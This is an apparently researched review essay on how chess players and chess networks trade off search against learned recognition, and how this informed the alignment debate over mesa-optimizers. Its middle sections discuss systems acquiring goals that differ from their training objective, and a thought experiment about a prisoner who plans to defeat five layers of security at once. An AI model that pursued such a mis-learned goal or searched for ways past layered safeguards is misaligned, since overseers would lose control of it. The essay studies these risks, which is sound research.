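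It was still weaker than the search it learned from. In a tournament between programs it rated 2299, against 2711 for Stockfish with the same twentieth of a second per move. With that gap, it should score about 0.09 points per game against Stockfish. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was also 2299, far below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

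Some of the program's failures came from having no memory of the game. It couldn't tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. In easily winning positions, several moves could all get the top estimate, and it sometimes switched between different ways of winning without finishing any of them. A person who had seen a forced checkmate would remember the plan. Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose when the five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, so the program occasionally relied on search.

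Adding layers might have helped if the network was using them to calculate further ahead. In tests with smaller networks, all the same size, performance improved with depth only up to about 16 layers.

### The strongest networks in 2025 and 2026

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger play from a 191-million-parameter network trained on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network rated 2374 when it used one forward pass per position and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rated 2299 on the same scale. Choosing a move in a single pass took less than a fiftieth of the computation that the older network needed.

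Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, then trained a released version of this network further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of about 8. They note that this was the best of many versions, so some of the gain may be luck. The result is, by a small margin, the strongest published for a chess network that chooses its moves in a single pass.

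These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) tested Ruoss and colleagues' largest network against Stockfish and rated it 2505, while other tests rated the same network 2299 and 2895. A version half the size scored 2584 in the *CHSM8* test. Miłosz and colleagues call these networks masters rather than grandmasters, because almost all the evidence from play against people comes from fast online games. The exception is a five-game exhibition against a player rated about 2100, which the network won 5–0. Nobody has tested the networks in games with several hours of thinking time. The extra time would help a human opponent much more than a network that does the same calculation for every move.

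Their play gets less reliable as the required calculation gets longer. The network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9% of puzzles with checkmate in one move, 92.6% with mate in three, 77.2% with mate in four, and 58.0% with mate in five. The drop is only partly due to longer puzzles giving it more chances to go wrong. If a mate in five becomes an ordinary mate in four after the first move, the network found that first move only about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2).

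Yet the networks can handle some positions where the consequences are many moves away. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognised a *fortress*, a defensive setup the stronger side can't break, and found the only move that kept the draw. The network also found grandmaster Nigel Short's famous plan of marching his king up the board in the middle of a game. So the number of plies is a poor measure of what a network can recognise, as long as similar situations came up often enough in training.

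When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on tactical puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Studies of human intuition often use tactical problems too. People don't train the way this network did, but the result is a reason not to treat success on such problems as a measure of general chess skill.

### What the programmers supplied

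These programs are good evidence that practice can turn search into recognition. The Hex network matched the search it had been trained to copy, without running any simulations itself, and the chess networks learned judgements that work in positions they have never seen. Researchers can also observe this change more directly than in people, because they can train a network on a search, remove the search, and measure what the network has learned.

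These programs show that search can be turned into intuition, but not that this explains human expertise. A chess player can't analyse hundreds of millions of positions, so people must learn from far fewer examples or in some other way. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) links System 1 to learning and System 2 to planning, but notes that nobody knows how similar the programs' thought processes are to human ones.

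The programs provide much less evidence about whether training can produce a system that searches. Silver and colleagues listed everything about Go that they had built into AlphaGo Zero, including the exact rules, the legal moves in each position, the scoring system and the symmetry of the board. They also wrote the tree search and the formula that guides it. Training improved the moves and evaluations that the search used, but the search was there from the first game. Hubinger and colleagues' analogy with evolution requires training to produce the search itself, because no one gave early humans a search procedure to copy.

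A network that has learned from a search might still develop some form of search within its own layers. "Without search" means only that the program around the network doesn't search, and Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

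## 2019 to 2022: the human case in the argument about mesa-optimizers

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of a mesa-optimizer in 2019, they argued from theory instead of from existing networks, because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems. That left humans as the standard example, since evolution doesn't plan but produced brains that do. Over the next few years, alignment researchers argued about whether humans really fit the definition and what human thinking implies for networks, mostly in posts and comments on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

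### Why evolution might have favoured search

One argument for expecting learned search concerns the variety of situations a system faces. A learning algorithm can do only a limited amount of work on the system. It can use that work to tune the system's behaviour for each situation in advance, or to build a system that works out what to do when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities.

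Suppose there are *N* situations, and each needs completely different behaviour. The learning algorithm has *P* bits to spend. Giving the system the ability to do *x* bits of search in any situation costs *f*(*x*) bits. The total work that benefits each situation is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The tuning is divided among all *N* situations, but the full search is available in each one. For example, suppose each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 situations, adding one bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each situation, so heuristics are the better choice. With 1,000 situations, it takes away only 0.05 bits from each, so search is far better. On this account, plants have simple behavior because evolution had to spread its tuning over a huge range of conditions, while animals with nervous systems can respond to the conditions they meet.

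Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For chess, the most doubtful is that each situation needs completely different behaviour. Most middlegame positions are new, but a chunk that a master learned in one game is useful in many others. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also evaluated positions it had never seen. If heuristics carry over this well, chess has far fewer distinct situations than positions, and the case for search is weaker.

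Another argument is that learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. A general method for solving mazes, for example, is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. So a learning algorithm that strongly favoured short descriptions might produce a system that can solve any maze, even if the system was trained on only one.

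This argument fits evolution better than it fits networks. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, so there is pressure for the brain to have a short description. Gradient descent sets every parameter of a network directly and lacks this pressure. Hubinger and colleagues also expected that penalizing a system for long running times would discourage search, because the learning algorithm would do better to work out useful heuristics in advance. The pressure that led humans to use search may therefore be mostly absent in networks.

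The human case also suggested how a searching system could end up with the wrong objective. Humans care about food, company and avoiding pain, which are much easier to act on than the spread of their genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The simpler goals that evolved in humans make this calculation unnecessary, much as recognising a good position spares a chess player from calculating to the end of the game. Hubinger and colleagues thought training might, for the same reason, give networks substitute goals that are easier to act on.

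### Three or four alternatives

Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett questioned the human example in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, arguing that people rarely search in the way the definition requires. He wrote that the brain usually considers "at most three or four alternatives" when making a decision, so the decision depends mostly on the heuristics that produce them. He also doubted that the brain compares these alternatives against an explicit objective, by which he meant one whose content an observer could easily extract.

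He gave no source for the number, but it fits the chess data well. The masters in Gobet's Swiss study considered an average of 3.2 base moves, and de Groot's grandmasters considered 4.2. However, the Swiss masters considered an average of 58 positions, or about 18 for each base move, and their longest lines averaged nine plies. A player can consider few alternatives and still search extensively by examining the consequences of each one at length. On one hard problem, Campitelli's grandmaster considered 487 positions.

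Barnett's claim that heuristics account for most of the choice holds up better. Choosing one move from about 35 legal ones takes about 5.1 bits of information. If recognition narrows the choice to 3.2 base moves, it supplies about 3.5 of those bits, or about two thirds, and comparing the remaining moves supplies the other 1.7. For the Class A players, who considered 6.5 base moves, recognition's share is slightly less than half.

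These shares are rough, since many legal moves are so bad that rejecting them takes no skill. They also cover only the choice of the first move. Recognition probably supplies many of the later moves in a player's calculations, as it does in Gobet's model, where 85% of the moves come from patterns. So a player can search a lot and still rely mostly on heuristics to choose moves.

Chess players in an experiment also have an unusual amount of time to think, whereas Barnett was writing about ordinary behaviour such as walking around, looking for food, talking and working. For some of these decisions, people may consider fewer than three or four alternatives. Klein's fire commanders usually acted without comparing any options.

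### Do people have to search to be dangerous?

Wei Dai replied that people plan deliberately when it matters, and that the 9/11 attackers, for example, must have searched through possible plans for one that served their goal. Barnett accepted that terrorist organisations might deliberate in this way, but said he was describing more typical human action.

This reply seems to miss the point, because the 2019 definition doesn't require a system to search all the time, and an occasional search could cause most of the harm. Another commenter illustrated this with three imaginary prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape.

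Most of the time, Bob behaves just like Carol. But if the prison has five independent layers of security and each works 90% of the time, Carol has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding that all five have failed at once. Bob can look for a plan that defeats all five together, so he is almost as dangerous as Alice. It therefore matters for safety whether any significant part of a system's behaviour comes from searching for ways to achieve a bad goal, even if heuristics produce the rest.

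Dai also argued that selection is the most important part of human decision-making, even if heuristics make most of the immediate decisions, because selection continually trains the heuristics. The game programs do learn this way, and human experts may too, although there is much less direct evidence for people. But this doesn't show that a person who acts on a trained heuristic is searching, just as a designer's search for a good shape doesn't make a bottle cap an optimizer.

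Dai also asked why an objective stored in the connections between neurons shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that he expected it to be very hard to extract any coherent objective from a human brain. The chess experiments can't settle this, because players say that a position is good or bad for White, but their comments don't show how the brain stores that judgement. Klein's commanders often took the first action that seemed good enough instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. So people clearly search some of the time, as the definition requires, but it is unclear whether they have an explicit objective.

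Barnett's other argument mattered more for AI safety. Humans are dangerous, so if they are not mesa-optimizers, a system can be dangerous without being one. The logic is valid, but the human case supports the conclusion only if people can be very dangerous without deliberate planning. The examples of the attackers and the prisoner suggest that much of the danger comes from planning.

He also gave an example that didn't depend on humans. A small network could be trained on a maze game where going to the nearest key is usually a good way to earn reward. It could learn to follow a wall until it sees a key and then move towards it. In a new maze where keys are no longer useful, it would still collect them skilfully, without comparing any plans. This shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing using only heuristics. But the example wasn't catastrophic, and Dai asked for a realistic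 example of a dangerous system that didn't search. Barnett said he was still looking for one.

One of the authors of the 2019 paper responded that he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the reward that trained it. Rohin Shah, who had already questioned whether search generalizes well, distinguished three possibilities:

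1. A system behaves badly in new situations in some arbitrary way.
2. It behaves as if it has a goal that differs from the training objective, however it works inside.
3. It contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and an objective.

Shah thought most readers of the paper worried about the last of these and should worry about the second instead. The distinction affects how researchers try to make systems safe, because a method that extracts the objective from a network's search procedure would work only if the network has such a procedure.

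Soon after Hubinger and colleagues published their 2019 definition, Abram Demski suggested a different distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each and return the best. A *control* process, like a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path and has to adjust as it goes. The 2019 definition covers selection but excludes control, even though a controller can be very effective.

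Demski pointed out that selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls the course of a real game by selecting among imagined moves. A good search also needs something like control, because it can't evaluate every option and has to choose which one to examine next. Human players make that choice largely by recognition, which is one reason it is hard to separate an expert's search from their heuristics.

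### Short programs and fast programs

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022), Ivan Vendrov challenged the compactness argument. He pointed out that compactness is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores how long that program takes to run.

An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The method takes one sentence to describe, but sorting ten different items takes an average of about 3.6 million shuffles. Similarly, search often replaces a long list of instructions with a short rule for finding good ones, but finding them takes computation.

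Vendrov thinks human programmers like search because their own time costs more than the computer's, so they prefer short programs. Gradient descent works under different limits. He describes it as adjusting a calculation with perhaps 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If the network uses some of its capacity to compare options, it has less left for better heuristics. He concludes that training is much less likely to produce search than commonly believed, and might produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead.

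Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted that limits on running time would discourage search. Vendrov argued that ordinary networks are under such a limit, while any pressure on them towards short descriptions is weak. He made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes, where no heuristic is good enough to replace search.

Chess is somewhere in between. It has enough regularities for networks to play at roughly master strength in a single forward pass, but they become less accurate when a position requires longer calculation. The argument from limited computation therefore doesn't rule out that search is useful to a chess network.

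One commenter doubted that humans could have been so successful without search. Vendrov answered that people succeed mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge, not because individuals are especially good at searching. Chess openings partly support him, since masters play thousands of moves that other people worked out. But somebody had to do that analysis first, so culture reduces how much each person has to search without making search unnecessary.

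Vendrov also agreed with Hubinger and colleagues that evolution is under pressure to keep the description of the brain short. So even if evolution favoured search in humans, that would be only weak evidence that gradient descent favours it in networks.

### Planning a trip to the shops

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied the same month in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He thought people who doubted that networks would learn to search had too narrow an idea of search. They imagined a system that produces complete plans and throws out the bad ones, which he called "babble and prune".

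People usually plan a trip to the grocery store by solving a series of smaller problems. Someone with a busy week might start with the calendar, because free time is scarce and shops are easy to find. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so the trip should be near the end of the day. The shopper can then pick whichever shop is on the way home. Each step rules out many plans that the shopper never has to consider.

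Breaking a large problem into smaller ones can save a lot of work. If a plan involves five choices with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible plans, but a planner who can settle the choices one at a time needs to consider at most 50 options. Wentworth accepted that people may list and compare options within a small problem, but he thought most of the useful work was in breaking up the large one.

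He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The process has to be *retargetable*, meaning that a different goal produces a different plan, but it doesn't have to compare complete plans. His main example was a colleague whose tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague did many of these tasks only once, so he couldn't have learned a separate set of heuristics for each.

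Wentworth gave two reasons why training might produce this ability despite its drawbacks. First, general methods exist for making new heuristics. For example, a person can simplify a maze by ignoring its walls, so that the shortest route is a straight line. The length of that line then helps the person choose which paths to try first in the real maze. Second, a system that can simplify problems like this doesn't need to store a separate heuristic for each one.

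The other reason is that large problems contain smaller problems of the same kind. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may involve finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A system that uses the same procedure for both, changing only the destination, needs less machinery than one with a separate procedure for each.

Vendrov wrote that the post had changed his expectations substantially, and that general methods for making heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like search. But he thought the argument from smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same component repeatedly. Transformers don't do this within a forward pass.

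They still disagreed about whether training favours compactness. Wentworth argued that if a network needs fewer parameters for some behaviour, the others are free to vary, so more settings of the parameters produce that behaviour and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov thought the usual training methods favour small parameter values, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. He argued that if Wentworth were right, it should be possible to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice its performance would suffer badly after it was shrunk by a factor of about two. Another commenter replied that being able to remove half the parameters was already a lot. Nobody in the exchange had a direct test of which behaviours training favours.

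Wentworth and Vendrov hardly disagreed about how people think. Wentworth wrote that human problem solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed, but he called this "not very search-like" because people directly evaluate so few possibilities. Wentworth counted it as search because it can solve a wide range of problems.

Vendrov's estimate of a few dozen is too low for Campitelli's grandmaster on hard problems. But more accurate counts would not have settled the disagreement, because the two men used different tests for what counts as search.

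The choice of test still matters when researchers study a network. Under Vendrov's definition, they should check whether it evaluates many options. Under Wentworth's, they should give it a new goal and see whether it makes a sensible new plan. A network could pass only one of these tests. For example, a chess program with a fixed objective might examine millions of positions but be unable to pursue any other goal.

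Most chess experiments can't show whether human search is retargetable, because the players always have the same goal of finding a good move. The Einstellung experiments come closest, because they changed the goal slightly. Experts had to find the *shortest* win, but the familiar checkmate kept drawing their attention. A pattern that was useful for winning got in the way of winning quickly, whereas Wentworth thinks good heuristics depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. This is only one small change of goal in one game, but it suggests that experts' heuristics are not always easy to redirect.

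### Chunks as a smaller space to search

In *Searching for Search*, written later in 2022 at the AI safety company Conjecture, NicholasKees and janus used the chess experiments to ask what a learned search would look like inside a network. They noted that people often search through a simplified version of a problem, or through its constraints, rather than directly through possible solutions. In chess, these constraints include the threats that any good move must deal with.

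In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus used chunking by chess masters as their example of simplification. They wrote that chunking gives masters no advantage when the pieces are placed at random, and inferred that masters' concepts leave out most possible arrangements of the pieces. That leaves fewer possibilities to search through, and a larger share of them are good.

They concluded from this that if a network simplifies its problems in a similar way, the candidates it evaluates may not look like moves or plans. Researchers who look inside it for a list of possible moves might not find one, even if it is searching through threats or other concepts. Compressed concepts should also be harder to recognise, because information looks more like random noise the more a network compresses it.

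The chess evidence supports the idea that experts simplify, but less neatly than the post suggests. Masters usually keep a small advantage on random boards, but this advantage probably comes from patterns that occur by chance and doesn't affect the argument much.

A more serious gap is that these experiments tested memory, so they show that masters store positions efficiently but not that they search through chunks when choosing a move. NicholasKees and janus also suggested that useful concepts such as a *pin*, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one, may not depend on the pieces' exact positions. However, Gobet and Simon's experiments with flipped boards suggest that players tie at least some of what they store to particular squares.

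NicholasKees and janus were unsure whether transformers search at all. A transformer would have to learn a separate copy of any procedure it needs to repeat in different layers, which makes many familiar search algorithms inefficient. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post mostly written in 2022 but published later, concludes more pessimistically that the idea of looking for search inside networks may be too confused to be worth pursuing.

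### A grandmaster with one second to move

In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) expected networks to work much like a chess grandmaster who has only one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably can't search many lines in that time and has to rely on heuristics, but these come from years of play, including many long searches. On this view, the grandmaster is using heuristics that past optimization shaped, rather than optimizing at that moment.

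They expected networks to combine many such heuristics with some search-like abilities, rather than run a tidy procedure such as Monte Carlo tree search. One of their reasons was that a forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, and they thought a network would play better by using those steps for good heuristics than for a little standard search.

None of the chess experiments gave grandmasters exactly one second. The closest is Campitelli's five-second test, in which the grandmaster found far more winning moves than the weaker players but still missed more than half of them. So heuristics can be very powerful with little time for search, but they aren't enough for every position. If the comparison with networks is right, a network that relies on heuristics should be strong in general but unreliable on positions that need exact calculation. The chess networks without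 programmed search do have this weakness.

The analogy also assumes that the grandmaster's heuristics came from earlier searches. The evidence for this is much better for machines than for people, because psychologists can't tell how much of a grandmaster's intuition came from calculation and how much from studying other people's games.

Hobbhahn and Peigné cited AlphaGo Zero as further evidence that a network can do well without search. They wrote that its network alone, rated 3,055, was stronger than the best human players. This seems to be wrong. The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol four games to one was rated 3,739 on the same scale. Its 80% score corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put Lee at roughly 3,500. Five games are too few for a precise rating, but the network alone was probably well below him. It was still a very strong player, so the example supports their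 general point.

Hobbhahn and Peigné described systems similar to Barnett's but labelled them differently. Barnett thought humans don't count as mesa-optimizers because they rely so much on heuristics. Hobbhahn and Peigné thought transformers already do some mesa-optimization because their heuristics approximate parts of a search. They expected this ability to increase gradually as models improved, with no clear point at which a network starts to optimize. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* likewise argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search.

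A looser definition of "mesa-optimizer" avoids some arguments about borderline cases, but it also makes calling a network a mesa-optimizer less informative. If heuristics that resemble the results of search are enough, then a grandmaster who has one second to move and a grandmaster who has half an hour both qualify, even though only the second can examine an unfamiliar plan before acting on it.

Some commenters thought *Clarifying mesa-optimization* underestimated how systematic a network's internal calculation could be. One cited research in which transformers learned from a few examples about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Later, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* that the transformer design itself favours learned optimization within a forward pass. However, learning a pattern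 from examples is different from choosing between actions, so such learning wouldn't show that a network plans.

Hobbhahn and Peigné made testable predictions. They expected that networks trained on chess or mazes would not solve them by repeating the same simple step, and that GPT-3 would use different internal machinery for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm works for both. They made a similar prediction for the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A standard algorithm solves it by building up the answer from smaller weight limits. One of the two wrote that finding this algorithm inside a trained network would change his view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

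## 2023 to 2026: measuring planning depth and the choice of when to think

Most figures for human search come from players who thought aloud, and nobody can name every move they imagine. Since 2023, psychologists have also used the moves people choose to infer how far ahead they plan. Others have used clock times from online chess games to study when people stop to think, which the older debate had mostly ignored.

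### A model of four-in-a-row

To infer planning from moves, researchers need a model that predicts what individual people will play, and nobody has a good enough one for chess. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line in any direction wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to work through.

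Their computer model starts with a heuristic evaluation that counts small patterns, such as two adjacent pieces or three in a line with room for a fourth, and gives credit for pieces near the centre. Each pattern has a weight, and the value of a position is one player's weighted total minus the other's.

The model then searches *best-first*, always extending the line that currently seems best for both players. In the paper's illustration, Black has two possible moves, which lead to positions worth 2.3 and 1.8 to Black. The model extends the first and evaluates three replies by White, worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply that is worst for Black, so Black's first move is now worth only 0.3. The second move, still worth 1.8, is now better, so the model extends it next. The model repeats this step until it stops, usually at a random point, and then plays the move with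 the highest value.

The model has to make mistakes because people do. It adds a random amount to every evaluation. It discards moves that look much worse than the best one, and these sometimes include the first move of a winning sequence. Before each move it also leaves out some patterns at random, because people overlook lines of three that are about to win. Occasionally it plays a random move.

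The model has ten adjustable numbers, including the pattern weights, the chance of overlooking a pattern and the chance of stopping the search. For each person, van Opheusden and colleagues looked for the settings that made the model most likely to choose that person's moves. Some positions are especially informative about planning, such as one where the move that looks best at a glance loses but another draws through a forced sequence ten moves long. Someone who often finds moves like that will get settings that produce a longer search. The researchers then ran the fitted model on 5,482 positions and defined the person's *planning depth* as the average length of its main line, in plies.

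The model predicted about 41% of the moves that 40 people made in games it had not been fitted to. Thirty observers watched clips of games and judged whether people or the model had played them, and they were right only 55% of the time. The squares the model visited in its search also resembled the squares players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. Eye movements are a separate kind of evidence, because the researchers had fitted the model only to the players' moves.

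### What changes with practice

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, for about three and a half hours in total. They gained about 90 Elo points between the first session and the last. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, meaning that players overlooked fewer patterns. Slightly worse pattern weights lowered their rating by about 7 points. These effects add up to 75 points rather than 90, but the difference is well within the margins of error.

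The researchers also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games in their spare time. These are the approximate changes from the beginning to the end of practice in both groups, calculated from the paper's trend lines:

| | Laboratory, five sessions | App, 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +86 | +90 |
| Planning depth, in plies | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Share of patterns overlooked | −5 percentage points | −2 percentage points |
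| Heuristic quality | −0.03 | +0.05 |

Heuristic quality is the correlation between a person's quick evaluations, as the model estimates them, and the true results with perfect play. App users started at 0.48, compared with 0.53 for the laboratory group, and had roughly caught up by the end. The laboratory group may have had little left to learn about such simple patterns.

These results fill a gap in the chess research, which mostly compared strong players with weak ones instead of following the same people as they improved. The laboratory group planned about one ply further by the last session, even though they were playing slightly faster. But they had practised for only a few hours, far less than the years a chess master puts in. In their comment on the study, Gobet and Waters accept that players searched deeper as they got better, and describe the game as relatively simple. Chess has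 many patterns that are not obvious to a beginner, so van Opheusden and colleagues expect that learning better patterns would account for more of the improvement there.

Deeper search is compatible with a role for recognition. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 19 trained players and 19 people new to the game ten seconds to memorise a position, much as Chase and Simon had done with chess. The trained players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game. In one position, 84% of them correctly replaced a line of three, compared with 42% of the newcomers. The researchers suggest that players who see these patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions per second, and so plan further. Gobet had made a similar prediction in 1997 using a computer model of chess search, in which a larger store of chunks allowed deeper search in the same time.

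Deeper planning did not always make people play better. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 plies greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but their playing strength did not improve. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit. It isn't clear why extra time would make people less attentive. The players used only a fraction of the time they had, so perhaps some of them relaxed when the limit was generous. This explanation came after the result and would need a separate test.

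### How much the depth estimates depend on the model

The model usually estimates planning depth at four to six plies, which is more than players report and more than some earlier studies found. This is partly because the model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has stopped changing. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimates are lower but still increase with skill. Later moves in the main line are also vaguer, because errors in the evaluations accumulate. The estimates are therefore better for comparing players than for measuring how many moves a player has clearly in mind.

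However, players may plan further ahead than they report. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews recordings of brain activity in which people seem to simulate sequences of steps 40 to 200 milliseconds apart. Other recordings show a slower process, at about 800 milliseconds per step, which is probably closer to what people experience as planning. Researchers don't yet know whether the two processes do different jobs.

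A harder problem is that recognition can look like search. The model's patterns contain at most four pieces. Suppose a player has learned to recognise a larger arrangement, such as two crossing lines that together force a win. The player can choose the winning move without calculating, but the model can only find it by searching, so an analysis based on the model would wrongly count the move as evidence of planning ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network examines no replies, yet it chooses many moves that normally require search.

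van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out patterns missing from their model. They did compare it with 22 alternatives, one of which had extra three-piece patterns, and stronger players had greater planning depth in every version where they could measure it. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on a minor choice in the design. All of these versions had a fairly small set of patterns, though, so they can't show how much of the increase in depth a richer store of patterns would explain.

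### The first time someone plays a game

The laboratory group's estimated planning depth was already about five plies in their first session. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied an even earlier stage, when people play a game for the first time. The researchers invented variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, and 302 people played a few of them once each. In one game the second player could move twice on the first turn, and in others a player who completed a line lost.

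Collins and colleagues tested several models against the 9,892 moves. One model looks a single step ahead and checks whether each move helps its own line or blocks the opponent's. Another, based on van Opheusden's model of experienced players, searches about five plies deep. On average, the one-step model gave the moves people played about 1.7 times as much probability as the five-ply model did. It also best explained play in 37 of the 41 games.

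People therefore seem to search very little when a game is new to them, and more once they know it. However, the deeper model also used a more elaborate evaluation, which could have caused some of its poor fit. Late in the games, when there were fewer moves left to consider, models with more look-ahead did about as well as the one-step model, so even beginners may plan ahead when it is easy enough.

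When playing against itself, the one-step model also needed about 500 times fewer evaluations than the deeper model. A person who has just read the rules has unreliable evaluations and may never play the game again, so a quick choice could well be the sensible one.

### When thinking is worth the time

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe several theories that treat thinking as something a person has to decide to do. In one, a person searches forward for a few steps and then relies on learned values for everything beyond that. Another step of search is worthwhile only if it might change the person's decision and the improvement would be worth more than the time it takes.

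Chess clocks make it possible to test this. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games from the chess site Lichess. They needed to know how much a player would gain by thinking in each position, so they ran the chess engine Stockfish at two depths. At depth 1 it evaluates the position after each move without looking further, which stands in for a player's first impression. At depth 15 it plays better than a grandmaster, and they treated its judgement as the truth. The benefit of thinking is then

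*U*(deep choice) − *U*(shallow choice)

where *U* is the chance of winning after a move, according to the deep search.

In one example, Black can take a pawn with the queen, and the shallow search recommends it. The deep search finds that this lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Black should offer to trade queens instead, so thinking prevents a loss. In another position, both searches recommend the same rook capture, so the benefit of thinking is zero.

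Players did think longer where it would help. When the benefit of thinking rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in games with one minute per player and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in both. Within one player's moves in a single game, the correlation was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so the pattern is clear across half a billion moves but would be hard to notice by watching someone play.

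The relationship was modestly stronger for higher-rated players. To check whether this was only because Stockfish's shallow search resembles strong players' first impressions, Russek and colleagues replaced that search with a program trained to imitate weaker players. The result was much the same.

The researchers don't know how players choose when to think, but recognition plausibly explains part of it. A player who has often seen attacks on an exposed king will notice the danger before working out the checkmate, and will know to think again before taking a tempting pawn. A player who misses the danger has no reason to stop and think. Weaker players may also gain less from thinking, because they often wouldn't find the better move anyway. The measure of how much thinking helps assumes that it always leads to the best move, so it overstates the benefit for these players.

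### Thinking without knowing the answer

A player can't know exactly how much thinking will help without doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an *expected* benefit, which treats the true value of each move as uncertain. Suppose two moves seem to give winning chances of 60% and 55%. If each estimate is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points, the second move could easily be better, and finding out would add about 3.5 percentage points to the player's chance of winning on average. If the estimates are typically wrong by only 1 point, finding out would add almost nothing.

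This expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when uncertainty was higher, even if their first choice turned out to be right. The calculation still uses the deep search to estimate how uncertain each move is, so it relies on some information that players wouldn't have.

The same idea helps to explain why chess players seem to waste time on choices that hardly matter. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined blitz games by players rated 2000 or higher, and linked longer thinking times to positions where the two best moves were almost equally good. Before analyzing them, a player can't easily tell two such moves from two with an important hidden difference. De Neys similarly proposed that people deliberate on reasoning problems when competing intuitions are close in strength.

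Thinking also uses up time that a player may need later. Russek and colleagues measured this effect by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Each extra second spent lowers the chance of winning by more than the one before, and by more still when the clock is low. Players should therefore think longer when the benefit is larger, but less than proportionally, and on average they did. Within a game, they were slowest in the middle and faster at both ends, although they should have sped up steadily as their time ran down. Memorised openings probably explain the fast start. Players may also use simple habits, such as spending a usual amount of time on a certain kind of position, instead of weighing the benefit of thinking against the time it takes on each move.

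None of this shows that the extra thinking produced better moves. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it did, using two middlegame positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times. The obvious move was the best one in one position, but in the other, a queen move gave winning chances about 15 percentage points higher than the obvious bishop move.

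People playing slower games took longer in both positions, but especially in the one where thinking could help. Their moves improved only in that position, and the improvement levelled off once they had a moderate amount of time. Weaker players gained the most, while stronger players already chose good moves in the fastest games. In the position with the obvious move, stronger players spent less time than weaker ones.

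These are only two positions, and Lichess players choose the speed of their games, so people in slow games may differ from people in fast ones. However, the results were similar when the researchers used the time remaining on the clock instead of the type of game.

People also seem to plan less when planning is less reliable. *Human planning in stochastic environments* found that as outcomes became more random, people made their first choice faster and planned less deeply. They also simplified the problem by acting as if the outcomes were certain.

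### How recognition and search develop together

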